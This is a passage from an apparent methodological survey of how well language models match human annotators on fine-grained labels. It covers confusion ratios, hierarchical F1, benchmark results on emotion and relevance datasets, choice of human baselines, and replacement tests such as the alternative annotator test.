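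Comparing observed confusions with the number expected by chance shows which labels are closest better than raw error counts do. The model and the human split between safe and harassment on six posts, and between harassment and threat on seven. But safe is a common label, so chance would produce about 24 splits of the first kind and ten of the second. The ratios of observed to chance confusion are therefore 0.25 and 0.69. For harassment and hate speech, the ratio is 1.04. Under Warrens's condition, merging two labels raises kappa if this ratio exceeds 1 − κ, which is 0.35 here. Harassment and threat meet this condition, as do harassment and hate speech.

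When a text can have several labels, the confusion matrix needs a different rule. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, put shared labels on the diagonal, then pair each label only the human gave with each label only GPT-4 gave. If the human chooses admiration and joy, and the model chooses joy, love and excitement, the text adds one agreement, on joy, and two confusions, admiration with love and admiration with excitement.

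Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 confused negative emotions with each other more often than with positive ones. But their matrices cover four negative emotions (anger, disgust, fear and sadness) and only one positive emotion (joy), so 12 of the 20 possible confusions are between negative emotions. They also found that many confusions were much more common in one direction than the other.

### Scoring a hierarchy level by level

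In the invented matrix, the model and the human agree on whether a post is safe for 92 of the 100 posts, a kappa of 0.83. Only the 56 posts that both called unsafe have two harm categories to compare. The categories match on 39 of these posts, or 70%, with a kappa of 0.55. A single kappa on all four labels is 0.65, which doesn't show that agreement is lower on harm categories than on safety.

Another useful figure is the share of errors that stay in the correct branch, which is 17 out of 25 here. *H²EDL* (2026) measures this share for image classifiers. When its method misclassified a photograph of an aircraft, it still got the manufacturer right 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a standard classifier of almost the same accuracy.

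This share should also be compared with chance. *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025) counts 12 positive, 11 negative and four ambivalent emotions in GoEmotions, which also has a neutral label. A model that chose its wrong labels at random from the other 27 would still get the polarity right in about 40% of its errors on positive and negative comments.

Hierarchical F1 combines the levels into one score. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) defines it using $A(x)$, the set containing label $x$ and every broader category above it. For a model label $m$ and a human label $h$,

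$$hP = \frac{|A(m) \cap A(h)|}{|A(m)|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|A(m) \cap A(h)|}{|A(h)|}, \qquad hF = \frac{2\,hP\,hR}{hP + hR}$$

A model that calls a threat harassment scores 0.5, because both labels fall under "unsafe", and one that calls it safe scores 0. If the model answers only "unsafe", it scores 0.67, so stopping at the broad category scores higher than guessing the wrong narrow one. The average over the invented matrix is 0.84.

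The score depends on how many levels the hierarchy has, because each extra level that two labels share adds credit. The study therefore leaves out kingdom and phylum, which are the same for all its samples. Scoring each level separately avoids this problem and shows which levels the errors occur at.

### Relief and joy in Chiaroscuro

The benchmark in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of absorption. It consists of 1,000 sentences, each about an event that pleases one person and upsets another. In one sentence, Maya wins a raffle and takes the prize while Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff, so the labels are joy for Maya and anger for Lena.

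GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences, using Reddit posts about personal conflicts as inspiration. The researchers banned 71 words and phrases that reveal emotions, such as "proud" and "smiles". Two people then chose an emotion for each person in each sentence and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Of the seven models given the same test, GPT-5.5 had the highest macro F1, at 67.3%, and Qwen3.5-9B the lowest, at 59.9%. The table gives GPT-5.5's results, including how many times it used each label, which was calculated from its precision and recall.

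| Emotion | Human labels | GPT-5.5 labels | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joy | 201 | 54 | 74.1% | 19.9% |
| Gratitude | 225 | 86 | 95.3% | 36.4% |
| Relief | 221 | 502 | 42.2% | 95.9% |
| Pride | 166 | 203 | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Excitement | 187 | 155 | 81.3% | 67.4% |
| Anger | 253 | 267 | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| Sadness | 174 | 145 | 76.6% | 63.8% |
| Disgust | 164 | 114 | 88.6% | 61.6% |
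| Embarrassment | 210 | 281 | 71.2% | 95.2% |
| Fear | 199 | 193 | 90.7% | 87.9% |

GPT-5.5 chose relief for half of the people with a positive emotion, more than twice as often as the human annotators did. In 290 of its 403 errors on positive emotions, it wrongly chose relief. It missed only 90 cases of pride and excitement combined, so the correct label for at least 200 of those 290 was joy or gratitude.

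GPT-5.5 also overuses embarrassment as a label for other emotions, though to a lesser degree. It wrongly applied anger 86 times, slightly more often than embarrassment, but it also missed 72 real cases of anger, so its total for anger is nearly right.

The other six models also overused relief, each choosing it between 355 and 560 times when it was the correct label only 221 times. Their recall was 28–41% for joy and 28–43% for gratitude. Models from five developers made the same mistake, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to be the cause.

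The benchmark can't show whether models' errors would stay within the correct polarity if they could choose any emotion. For each person, the models and the human annotators chose from five emotions that already had the correct polarity, so all of GPT-5.5's errors necessarily stay within it.

A missing definition may explain part of the problem. When generating the sentences, Bommana and colleagues required relief to follow a threat or worry, and treated a good outcome without either as joy. The instructions to the tested models don't include this rule. In a story about conflict, a good outcome can look like the end of a worry, so relief is an understandable answer even when the sentence mentions no threat.

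People also found joy the hardest of the ten emotions, but they did far better than the models. Before discussion, the two annotators agreed on 83.9% of positive emotions and 88.5% of negative ones. GPT-5.5 matched the final labels for 60% of positive emotions and 77% of negative ones.

Merging joy, gratitude and relief would raise GPT-5.5's agreement on positive emotions to at least about 80%. But the merged category would contain 65% of the positive cases, so an annotator who always chose it would reach 65% agreement.

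### Emotions in app reviews

In *What About Emotions?* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,112 sentences from mobile app reviews, no single label dominates the errors. The labels are eight emotions, "neutral", and "reject", which marks unreadable text. Three people labeled each sentence, and a label counted if at least two gave it. GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same guidelines, and the researchers combined the models' answers in a similar way.

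| Label | Human labels | Model labels | F1, models | F1, individual people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joy | 372 | 346 | 71% | 91% |
| Sadness | 303 | 274 | 78% | 86% |
| Anticipation | 182 | 210 | 84% | 89% |
| Trust | 151 | 110 | 60% | 83% |
| Surprise | 54 | 29 | 29% | 69% |
| Disgust | 49 | 49 | 42% | 71% |
| Anger | 27 | 48 | 45% | 73% |
| Fear | 24 | 21 | 36% | 76% |
| Neutral | 88 | 108 | 53% | 77% |
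| Reject | 22 | 18 | 85% | 86% |

The model counts again come from precision and recall. Labels can be wrong even when their total is correct. For example, the models used disgust 49 times, the same as the humans, but fewer than half of those labels were right.

Some of these scores look worse because the emotions are rare, as with toxic comments. The models labeled only 3% of the sentences without anger as angry, but that was enough to lower precision to 35%. Rarity doesn't lower recall in this way, so the gaps in recall are harder to dismiss. The models found 22% of the sentences expressing surprise and 33% of those expressing fear, while individual people found 75% and 79%. But there were only 24 cases of fear, so each one changes recall by about four points.

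The scores for individual people are too high because each person's own vote helped decide the reference label. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators avoids this bias. It averaged 0.69 between people and ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 between models and people. The models still did worse than people, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

Some labels have unusual meanings in this codebook. Sadness covers bug reports, disgust covers giving up on an app, and trust covers satisfaction with how well an app meets the user's needs. The human annotators split between joy and trust on "I just love this notebook." Motger and colleagues added rules for separating such pairs and suggest that merging closely related emotions could improve classification.

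### GoEmotions at three levels

GoEmotions groups its categories in a hierarchy, so the same answers can be scored at 28, seven and four categories. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* scored small open models this way and also prompted them for the seven and four categories directly. The table gives macro F1 for the six larger models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters.

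| Model | 28 labels | Merged to 7 | Asked for 7 | Merged to 4 | Asked for 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 | 0.334 | 0.338 | 0.376 | 0.357 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.335 | 0.438 | 0.351 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.208 | 0.371 | 0.329 | 0.488 | 0.410 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.250 | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.440 | 0.413 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.245 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.398 | 0.433 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.289 | 0.360 | 0.366 | 0.433 | 0.409 |

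For five of the six models, asking for fine labels and merging them into four categories worked better than asking for the four categories directly, so the case for this method isn't limited to ordered scales. The word "ambiguous" may be part of the reason. The prompt doesn't explain that it covers surprise, confusion, curiosity and realization, so a model can recognise curiosity in a comment without knowing that it counts as "ambiguous" in the dataset.

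Even when asked directly for one of just four categories, these models were right on only 46–50% of comments. Always answering "neutral" would be right on 35%. Four-way sentiment in GoEmotions is much harder than telling positive from negative.

Some errors at the finest level occur because the model gives an answer outside the label set. When the prompt didn't list the 28 labels, 19–49% of answers matched none of them. For example, the smallest Llama model labeled "Btw–I love your flair!" as "Positive Emotional State" instead of "love". This answer has the right polarity but counts as an error at every level because it isn't one of the 28 labels.

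These models are old and small, but newer ones also make errors with broad emotion families. *EmoS* (2026) tested Gemini-3 and Qwen-3-omni-flash on a multimodal pilot set with six basic emotions and neutral, and both were right less than 70% of the time.

Models differ in which labels they overuse. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times each. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B used disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did. Qwen3-8B hardly overused disapproval but chose neutral 16 points more often than people did.

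Part of the overuse comes from how the study counts labels. The human shares add up to 100% for each comment, but a model could choose several emotions in one answer. If the model shares also added up to 100%, the differences between model and human shares across the 28 labels would add up to zero. They add up to about 57 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 100 for Llama, so Llama gave about one extra label per comment. Even so, both models overuse disapproval much more than any other label.

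Gratitude was the easiest label in this study, with a correlation between human and model rates of 0.63–0.76, compared with 0.10–0.15 for approval. In Chiaroscuro, gratitude was one of the hardest labels. Inoshita and colleagues attribute high agreement to telltale words such as "thank", which Reddit comments often contain and Chiaroscuro removes. The emotions that models confuse may therefore vary with the kind of text.

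Classifiers trained on different datasets can also apply the same label at different rates. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained classifiers on three emotion datasets and ran them on the same 2,765 texts. The fear classifier trained on one dataset flagged 71% of the texts, while the one trained on GoEmotions flagged 8%. Yet their rankings of the texts from least to most fearful had a correlation of 0.90.

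Combining GoEmotions' separate nervousness label with fear barely narrowed the gap. The gap came mostly from different thresholds, which a researcher can adjust using a few human labels. For surprise, two of the classifiers disagreed about which texts expressed it, with a rank correlation of only 0.33, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

### Political and medical codebooks

Codebooks often define a category more narrowly than its everyday name suggests. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026) notes this in a study of how well models apply the Manifesto Project's codebook for classifying statements in party manifestos. A model that relies on the name can therefore choose the right policy area but the wrong code within it. One precaution is to define broad categories by what they contain. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) bases its descriptions of parliamentary topics on their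 subtopics, so "macroeconomics" explicitly covers inflation, unemployment and taxes.

Researchers sometimes merge difficult categories before they test the model. For *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), coders began with 12 topics for politicians' tweets and reduced them to nine because some boundaries were unclear. Crime and security became one topic, and identity and nationalism became another. GPT-4.1-mini then reached a kappa of 0.80, close to the 0.85 between the two human coders.

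The coders' kappa is based on all 204 tweets they both labeled, while the model's is based only on the 173 on which they agreed. The model still got 17% of these clearer cases wrong. Scores on the original 12 topics would have shown how much merging topics helped.

Agreement doesn't always fall at deeper levels of a hierarchy. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared two methods of generating categories for software problems. In a four-level hierarchy from one method, agreement between annotators fell from 0.469 at the top to 0.372 at the bottom. With the other method, it stayed roughly stable and was 0.469 at the bottom. The study links the fall to redundant or overly fine categories, which any annotator would find hard to apply.

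*Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field* (2026) tested whether models could tell how two research topics are related. After training on the task, the best model recognised 194 of 200 unrelated pairs. The models had most trouble deciding whether two related topics were equivalent or one was broader. The smallest model labelled 40 pairs of equivalent topics as a broader and a narrower topic. Assigning codes to patient records is a different task, but the same confusion there would put a record at the wrong level of a codebook.

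### Opinions and their targets

Some annotation tasks are called fine-grained because they require more than a label. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) had models find each opinion in laptop and restaurant reviews. In "lobster ravioli was very salty", the target is "lobster ravioli", the opinion word is "salty" and the polarity is negative. A model could fail to match targets to opinion words even if it understood every label.

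These are the F1 scores of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters:

| Reviews | Polarity | Target | Opinion words | Target and polarity | Target and opinion words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptops, 2014 | 85% | 66% | 73% | 58% | 51% |
| Restaurants, 2014 | 90% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 71% |
| Restaurants, 2015 | 90% | 77% | 78% | 71% | 68% |
| Restaurants, 2016 | 89% | 79% | 81% | 73% | 70% |

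Scores for polarity approach or reach 90%, while scores for pairs of targets and opinion words are 51–71%. Negi and colleagues conclude that linking the two is the main bottleneck. This doesn't follow from the scores, because a pair counts only if the model also finds the exact words of both the target and the opinion. For the laptop reviews, multiplying the separate scores for targets and opinion words gives 48%, slightly below the actual pair score of 51%. The product is also slightly below the pair score for the restaurant reviews. Missed phrases or wrong phrase boundaries could therefore account for most of the gap, even if the model correctly linked every phrase it found.

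Polarity is still easier than the rest of the task when the model has to attach it to a target. When the model found the right target, it appears to have given the right polarity about 88–95% of the time, based on dividing the fourth column of scores by the second.

Chiaroscuro also has a relational element, because a model must work out which person feels what. A classifier trained on GoEmotions scored 79.6% on GoEmotions comments and 29.0% on Chiaroscuro, with the same ten emotions in both tests. Bommana and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to match emotions to particular people. The lack of emotion words in Chiaroscuro could also explain it, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

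Negi and colleagues also tested a task with finer labels, in which the model gives each opinion a category made of an entity and an attribute, such as "battery" and "quality". The restaurant reviews have 12 such categories and the laptop reviews have 112. On laptops, the same Qwen3 model scored 63% for the entity, 53% for the attribute and 36% for the full category. If errors on the two parts were independent, the full-category score would be about 33%, so moderate errors on each part are enough to explain the low score. In one sentence praising a computer's performance, a model of this size chose "laptop, general" instead of "laptop, operating performance", which is scored as completely wrong for the full category even though the entity is right.

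## How well humans agree on the same fine labels

A model's score on fine labels means little without a human baseline on the same metric. In one experiment, *AltRA-Test* replaced one of three human labels on each item with a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then measured agreement among the three labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 on ChaosNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 0.28 for three humans. On a dataset about loneliness, it was 0.57, compared with 0.90 for three humans. The ChaosNLI result is therefore better, even though the score is lower.

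### Choosing the people to compare with

Researchers often compare a model's agreement with the human majority to agreement between two people. This favours the model because a majority label averages out individual quirks, so almost anyone will match it more often than they match one other person.

The fixed-correlation case from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Two annotators whose perceptions correlate at 0.8 have a kappa of 0.33 on five equal grades. Scoring one of them against the consensus of a large panel of similar people raises the correlation to about 0.89, the square root of 0.8, and kappa to about 0.45. A model with a kappa of 0.45 against that consensus would therefore seem to beat a human baseline of 0.33, even though it is only as good as a typical person. A fairer method is to hold one person out and score both that person and the model against everyone else.

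A single reference label also hides how much people disagreed. In *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded legal documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant to a search query. The researchers averaged and rounded the grades to get one reference label for each of 812 pairs of queries and documents. The reference label was "partially relevant" for 145 pairs, but the auditors unanimously chose that grade for only 11 of those. On 150 pairs, one auditor chose "irrelevant" and another chose "relevant". Many of the "partially relevant" labels are therefore averages of different grades, and it is hard to say what a model should have done to match them.

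The most useful human baseline comes from the kind of people whose judgement the labels should represent. Careless crowd workers set a low baseline, so a model can beat them without being good. Experts set a higher one, which suits labels that take training to apply. For sentiment or toxicity, though, an expert's reaction isn't obviously more correct than an ordinary reader's.

### Search relevance, judged again

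People also agree less when the labels get finer. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), eight academics who study search re-graded passages from TREC 2019. Each of the 43 queries had two new annotators, who used the original four grades without seeing the original labels. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, for the original assessor and the two new annotators together, and Cohen's kappa for the two new annotators alone.

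| Queries | All three, four grades | All three, binary | New pair, four grades | New pair, binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Parry and colleagues describe agreement on four grades as near-random and say that binary labels generally improve it by around ten points. The actual gains for all three annotators range from 9 to 22 points. "Near-random" is slightly too strong for kappas of 0.17 to 0.28, but a model with these scores would look very poor.

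The new pairs' average kappa, weighted by number of queries, falls from 0.39 on binary labels to 0.21 on four grades. This is close to the expected fall, since a binary kappa of 0.39 corresponds to a four-grade kappa of about 0.22 when the correlation is fixed and the groups are equal in size. The stronger models' kappa also fell by about the expected amount.

GPT-4o's kappas for TREC 2019, 0.36 on four grades and 0.50 on two classes, don't show that it is better than people at this task, because they cover a different mix of passages from the human scores. Parry and colleagues re-graded every passage with an original grade of 1 or higher, but only a sample of those graded 0. The new annotators left 87% of the sampled 0s unchanged, so they would mostly have agreed with the original grades on the remaining 0s too. A fair comparison would need GPT-4o's score on the re-graded passages alone.

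Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what the searcher wanted. The annotators saw only the query, not its purpose. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", where kappa was 0.06, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every passage, imagining a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions.

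On "is cdg airport in main paris", the annotators largely agreed that a high grade required distances or travel times. For the lower grades, one accepted related travel information, such as costs, while the other required at least a statement of where the airport was. Their kappa was 0.08. Better instructions could settle this kind of disagreement, but the original ones don't specify which rule a model should follow.

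### Models that agree with each other

NormasTCU allows a much cleaner comparison because people and models graded the same pairs on the same three-grade scale. Fernandes and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian Portuguese model. Each model graded the pairs with two prompts, one for a grade alone and one for a short reason followed by a grade, which gave six model annotators.

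Quadratic kappa was 0.55–0.73 between human annotators, 0.63–0.91 between model annotators, and 0.32–0.53 between a human and a model. The models fall short of the human baseline here, because even the highest human–model agreement was below the lowest agreement between two humans.

The pairs on which all the auditors agreed are even more informative, because human disagreement can't explain the models' errors on them. Grades range from 0 to 2, and the average error in the table is the model's grade minus the average human grade, averaged across all pairs.

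| Model and prompt | Average error | Matched 360 unanimous "irrelevant" | Matched 66 unanimous "relevant" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | +0.08 | 77% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reason first | +0.18 | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, grade only | +0.47 | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini, reason first | +0.45 | 53% | 86% |
| Sabiazinho-4, grade only | +0.47 | 62% | 86% |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | +0.52 | 48% | 85% |

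All six model annotators graded too high on average. GPT-5 mini gave a higher grade to nearly half of the documents that the auditors unanimously considered irrelevant. But the models saw only the text of each document, while the auditors also saw its title and summary, and knew the documents well because they had curated the collection. This extra information may explain some of the gap.

The high agreement between models is not evidence that their labels are right, because models that share a tendency to overrate documents will agree on many of the same wrong grades. Some of the agreement comes from comparing a model with itself, since the highest kappa, 0.91, is between GPT-5 mini's labels under two prompts. But different models also agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with a human.

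A rough calculation shows that independent errors can't account for this pattern. If the auditors and models were measuring the same thing with independent random errors, the correlation between the two groups should be about the geometric mean of the correlations within them. Even the lowest kappas within the two groups, 0.55 and 0.63, would give 0.59, but the highest human–model kappa is 0.53. Quadratic kappa isn't quite a correlation, and the models' higher average grades account for part of the shortfall. Still, the models evidently share something that the auditors don't.

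Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about agreement between models. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, they applied six models to ten tasks, such as judging whether a summary of some code is accurate. On tasks where the models largely agreed with each other, they also tended to agree with people. The researchers therefore propose using agreement between models as an easy way to decide whether a task suits a model.

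This is a reasonable way to rule tasks out. If several good models can't agree on a label, we have little reason to trust any one of them. High agreement is much weaker evidence, because models can also agree by making the same errors. The NormasTCU models would easily have passed such a check. The ten software tasks also came from only five datasets, so the correlation is based on less evidence than ten separate datasets would provide.

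### When models do better than the human baseline

The evidence on evaluative language suggests the opposite. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* used sentences from TED talks. Annotators first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation, then which kind: affect (a feeling), judgement (of a person's character or behaviour) or appreciation (of a thing). A class of 24 linguistics students labelled the talks, with two students per talk, and a senior researcher labelled a sample of 440 sentences as the reference. The table gives average Krippendorff's alpha.

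| Annotators | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

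The models agreed with the senior researcher about as well as the students did on the coarse question, and better than the students did on all three finer categories. The definitions are hard to apply, even for trained students, who scored below the models' 0.23–0.33 for judgement. Given "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose appreciation because the speaker was describing a period of time, and the other chose judgement, probably because "weird" often describes people.

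The students' agreement score with the senior researcher covers all three annotators, so it also includes the students' agreement with each other. A rough correction for this gives about 0.26 for affect, 0.15 for judgement and 0.28 for appreciation, all still below the models' scores.

This baseline is weak, however, because the students weren't native English speakers and had no time to discuss their disagreements. A second senior researcher might have agreed with the first much more often than the models did. The models were also biased towards affect. They found 84–90% of the sentences expressing affect but only 16–22% of those expressing judgement, and they often labelled judgement as affect. Doing better than the students therefore doesn't show that the models' errors came from the task.

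A study of emotions in social media posts avoids relying on one expert by asking the people who wrote the posts. For Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 people submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of the 28 GoEmotions categories each one expressed. Six outside readers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the posts as well. These are the macro F1 scores of each group's majority vote against the author's labels:

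| Annotators | 28 labels | Seven groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Readers different from the author | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Models | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Merging the labels into seven groups helped people and models by almost the same amount, 0.15 and 0.17 for the two sets of readers and 0.14 for the models, so there is no sign here that fine emotion labels are a particular problem for models. Even then, neither the readers nor the models were very good at recovering what the author had marked. Some posts don't contain the information. For example, one author introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley face, and marked the post as love, excitement and optimism.

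The models' advantage on 28 labels is less impressive than it looks because their higher F1 came from recall. Their recall was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for the similar readers and 0.24 for the different ones, partly because the models marked more emotions per post. Their precision was 0.38, the same as that of the similar readers and just above the 0.36 of the different ones. Majority voting may also have lowered the human readers' scores more. If three readers each notice a different emotion, the majority label includes none of the three, whereas models that mostly agree with each other keep the emotions they mark.

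Authors' labels aren't a perfect standard either. The researchers judged that 9.2% of them clearly didn't fit the post, but kept those posts because an author may know something a reader doesn't. Authors' labels are also the right reference only for some purposes. A therapy chatbot should respond to what the writer feels, but a moderator deciding whether a comment is insulting may care more about how readers take it.

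### Dividing errors between the task and the model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to calculate how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. They establish a reference label for each item, then have two new people label a small sample using the instructions the model was given. They count labels that are off by one grade separately from those off by two or more, because a one-grade error usually means the boundary between grades is unclear, while a larger error suggests a misunderstanding of the concept.

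For each type of error, let $h$ be the share of items that people get wrong in that way and $m$ the share that the model gets wrong. The method divides $m$ into a task part $T$ and a model part $M$:

$$T = \frac{h}{h+m}\,m, \qquad M = m - T = \frac{m^2}{h+m}$$

If people make adjacent errors on 20% of items and the model makes them on 30%, the task part is 12% and the model part is 18%.

Xu and colleagues applied this to four education datasets with three to six ordered levels, including ratings of grammar and of how well teachers build on students' answers. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four. Almost all of the improvement was in the model part of the error, and the task part changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that better models reduce their own errors but can't do much about ambiguity in the task.

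The formula would produce much of the same pattern whether or not that conclusion is true. If people are wrong on 20% of items and a new model reduces the error rate from 40% to 30%, the task part falls only from 13.3% to 12%, while the model part falls from 26.7% to 18%. The formula assigns 87% of the improvement to the model part without using any information about which items improved.

The formula also gives an odd result for a model that is exactly as accurate as people. If both are wrong on 20% of items, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task and half to the model. Under the usual human baseline, the model would have no excess error.

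The method uses only overall error rates and doesn't check whether people and the model go wrong on the same items. Shared errors would be much better evidence that the items are ambiguous. The human error rates are also imprecise because the main results use 20 items per task and two annotators. With that sample, an error rate of 20% has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points.

Separating small errors from large ones is still useful. The two annotators ranked the four tasks by how clear the boundaries and concepts felt, and their rankings matched the kinds of errors they had made. But for most purposes, a researcher can report $h$ and $m$ side by side for each type of error, then look at the model's errors on items where people agree.

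### Testing whether a model can replace a person

The alternative annotator test turns the human baseline into a yes-or-no decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three annotators and a sample of about 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
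2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as the person does, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
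4. Repeat for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Three people called the photograph of a run-down street described at the start slightly negative, and two called it negative. The model answered negative, which is wrong by the majority label. If one of the three who said slightly negative is left out, the remaining four people are evenly split, so the model and the person left out each match two of them. If one of the two who said negative is left out, the model and that person each match one of the remaining four. The model therefore ties with each of the five people.

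A model can pass with a low score on one dataset and fail with a higher score on another, partly because of how well humans agree. On WAX, a dataset with 16 categories for the relationship between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority label 38% of the time and passed. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, it matched 68% of the time and failed against all three experts, despite the more generous allowance. Humans agreed much less on WAX, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 compared with 0.49 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench also had fewer items, which makes it harder to pass.

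Two of the ten datasets come close to testing the effect of finer labels, because both use restaurant reviews. One has three categories for sentiment towards aspects of the restaurant, and the other has ratings of one to five stars. GPT-4o beat nine of the ten crowd workers on each. The comparison isn't direct because the tasks and scoring differ, but GPT-4o was about as good a substitute for a crowd worker on the finer scale as on the coarser one.

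A model can pass without being as good as a person, because an allowance of 0.2 lets it pass even if the person does better on noticeably more items. Calderon and colleagues justify the allowance by the low cost of model labels, which is sensible for a researcher with a limited budget. But the result then depends on the allowance, so researchers should choose it before they run the test.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the majority label, or the average if the labels are numbers. That is fine if a researcher wants one label per item. But a researcher who wants to know how often people find a joke offensive needs the minority views too, and such a model would leave them out even with a perfect score. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version of the test for such tasks.

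When people disagree a lot, a model is less likely to pass because the comparison with the remaining annotators becomes noisy. AltRA-Test can instead become easier to pass. It replaces one label in each group of three and allows human disagreement to rise by up to 10%, so the allowance is largest when people agree least. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. The test's developers therefore recommend it only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Several groups of TREC annotators would have been close to that limit.

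AltRA-Test seems to work well when the right answers are known. People were right 94% of the time on a set of small photographs with known contents. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each model. Most fine-grained labels have no known right answer, so these checks can't show that the test works equally well for them.

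### Items with more than one defensible label

All of these baselines count different labels as disagreement, but two people with the same opinion may choose different labels. Both may think that a photograph could reasonably be either negative or slightly negative, but if they have to choose one, they may choose differently.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan (2025) argues that how good models look, and which ones look best, depends on whether people may give more than one label, how researchers combine the labels and which agreement score they use.

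An invented example shows how the ranking of two models can reverse when any defensible label counts as correct. Suppose half of the items have one defensible label and the other half have two, one harsher and one milder. When people must choose between the two, they pick the harsher label 80% of the time. Model A always gives a defensible label and picks the milder one when there are two. Model B picks the harsher one but gets 10% of the clear items wrong. Scored against a single human label, A gets 60% and B gets 85%. But B gives a label that people would reject on 5% of all items, and A never does.

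Finer labels probably make reasonable disagreement more common, since two neighbouring grades are more likely to both be defensible. One example from NormasTCU is the query "regimento interno", or "rules of procedure". The court and its training institute each have their own rules, so an auditor could reasonably accept documents about both or only the court's. Asking auditors to mark every grade they would accept would distinguish this kind of disagreement from a mistake.

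The objection is that such a standard can become too easy to meet. If annotators accept three of five grades, a model that can barely tell the grades apart will often count as right. Some disagreements are also mistakes, because people misread texts and forget instructions. And a model that always gives a defensible label can still produce the wrong totals. In the invented example, a researcher counting harsh labels would get very different numbers from model A than from people, even though all of A's labels were acceptable.

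## Why models miss fine distinctions and what restores them

A model that agrees with people on polarity but not on finer grades could be going wrong in two ways. It may rank texts much as people do but place the cutoffs between grades differently, like a strict teacher who gives a B where a colleague would give an A. Or it may have lost the information that separates neighbouring grades, so its choice between "negative" and "slightly negative" is little better than a guess. The relevance runs described earlier include a likely case of each. One run never gave the top grade, and another run's 3s were hardly more reliable than its 2s.

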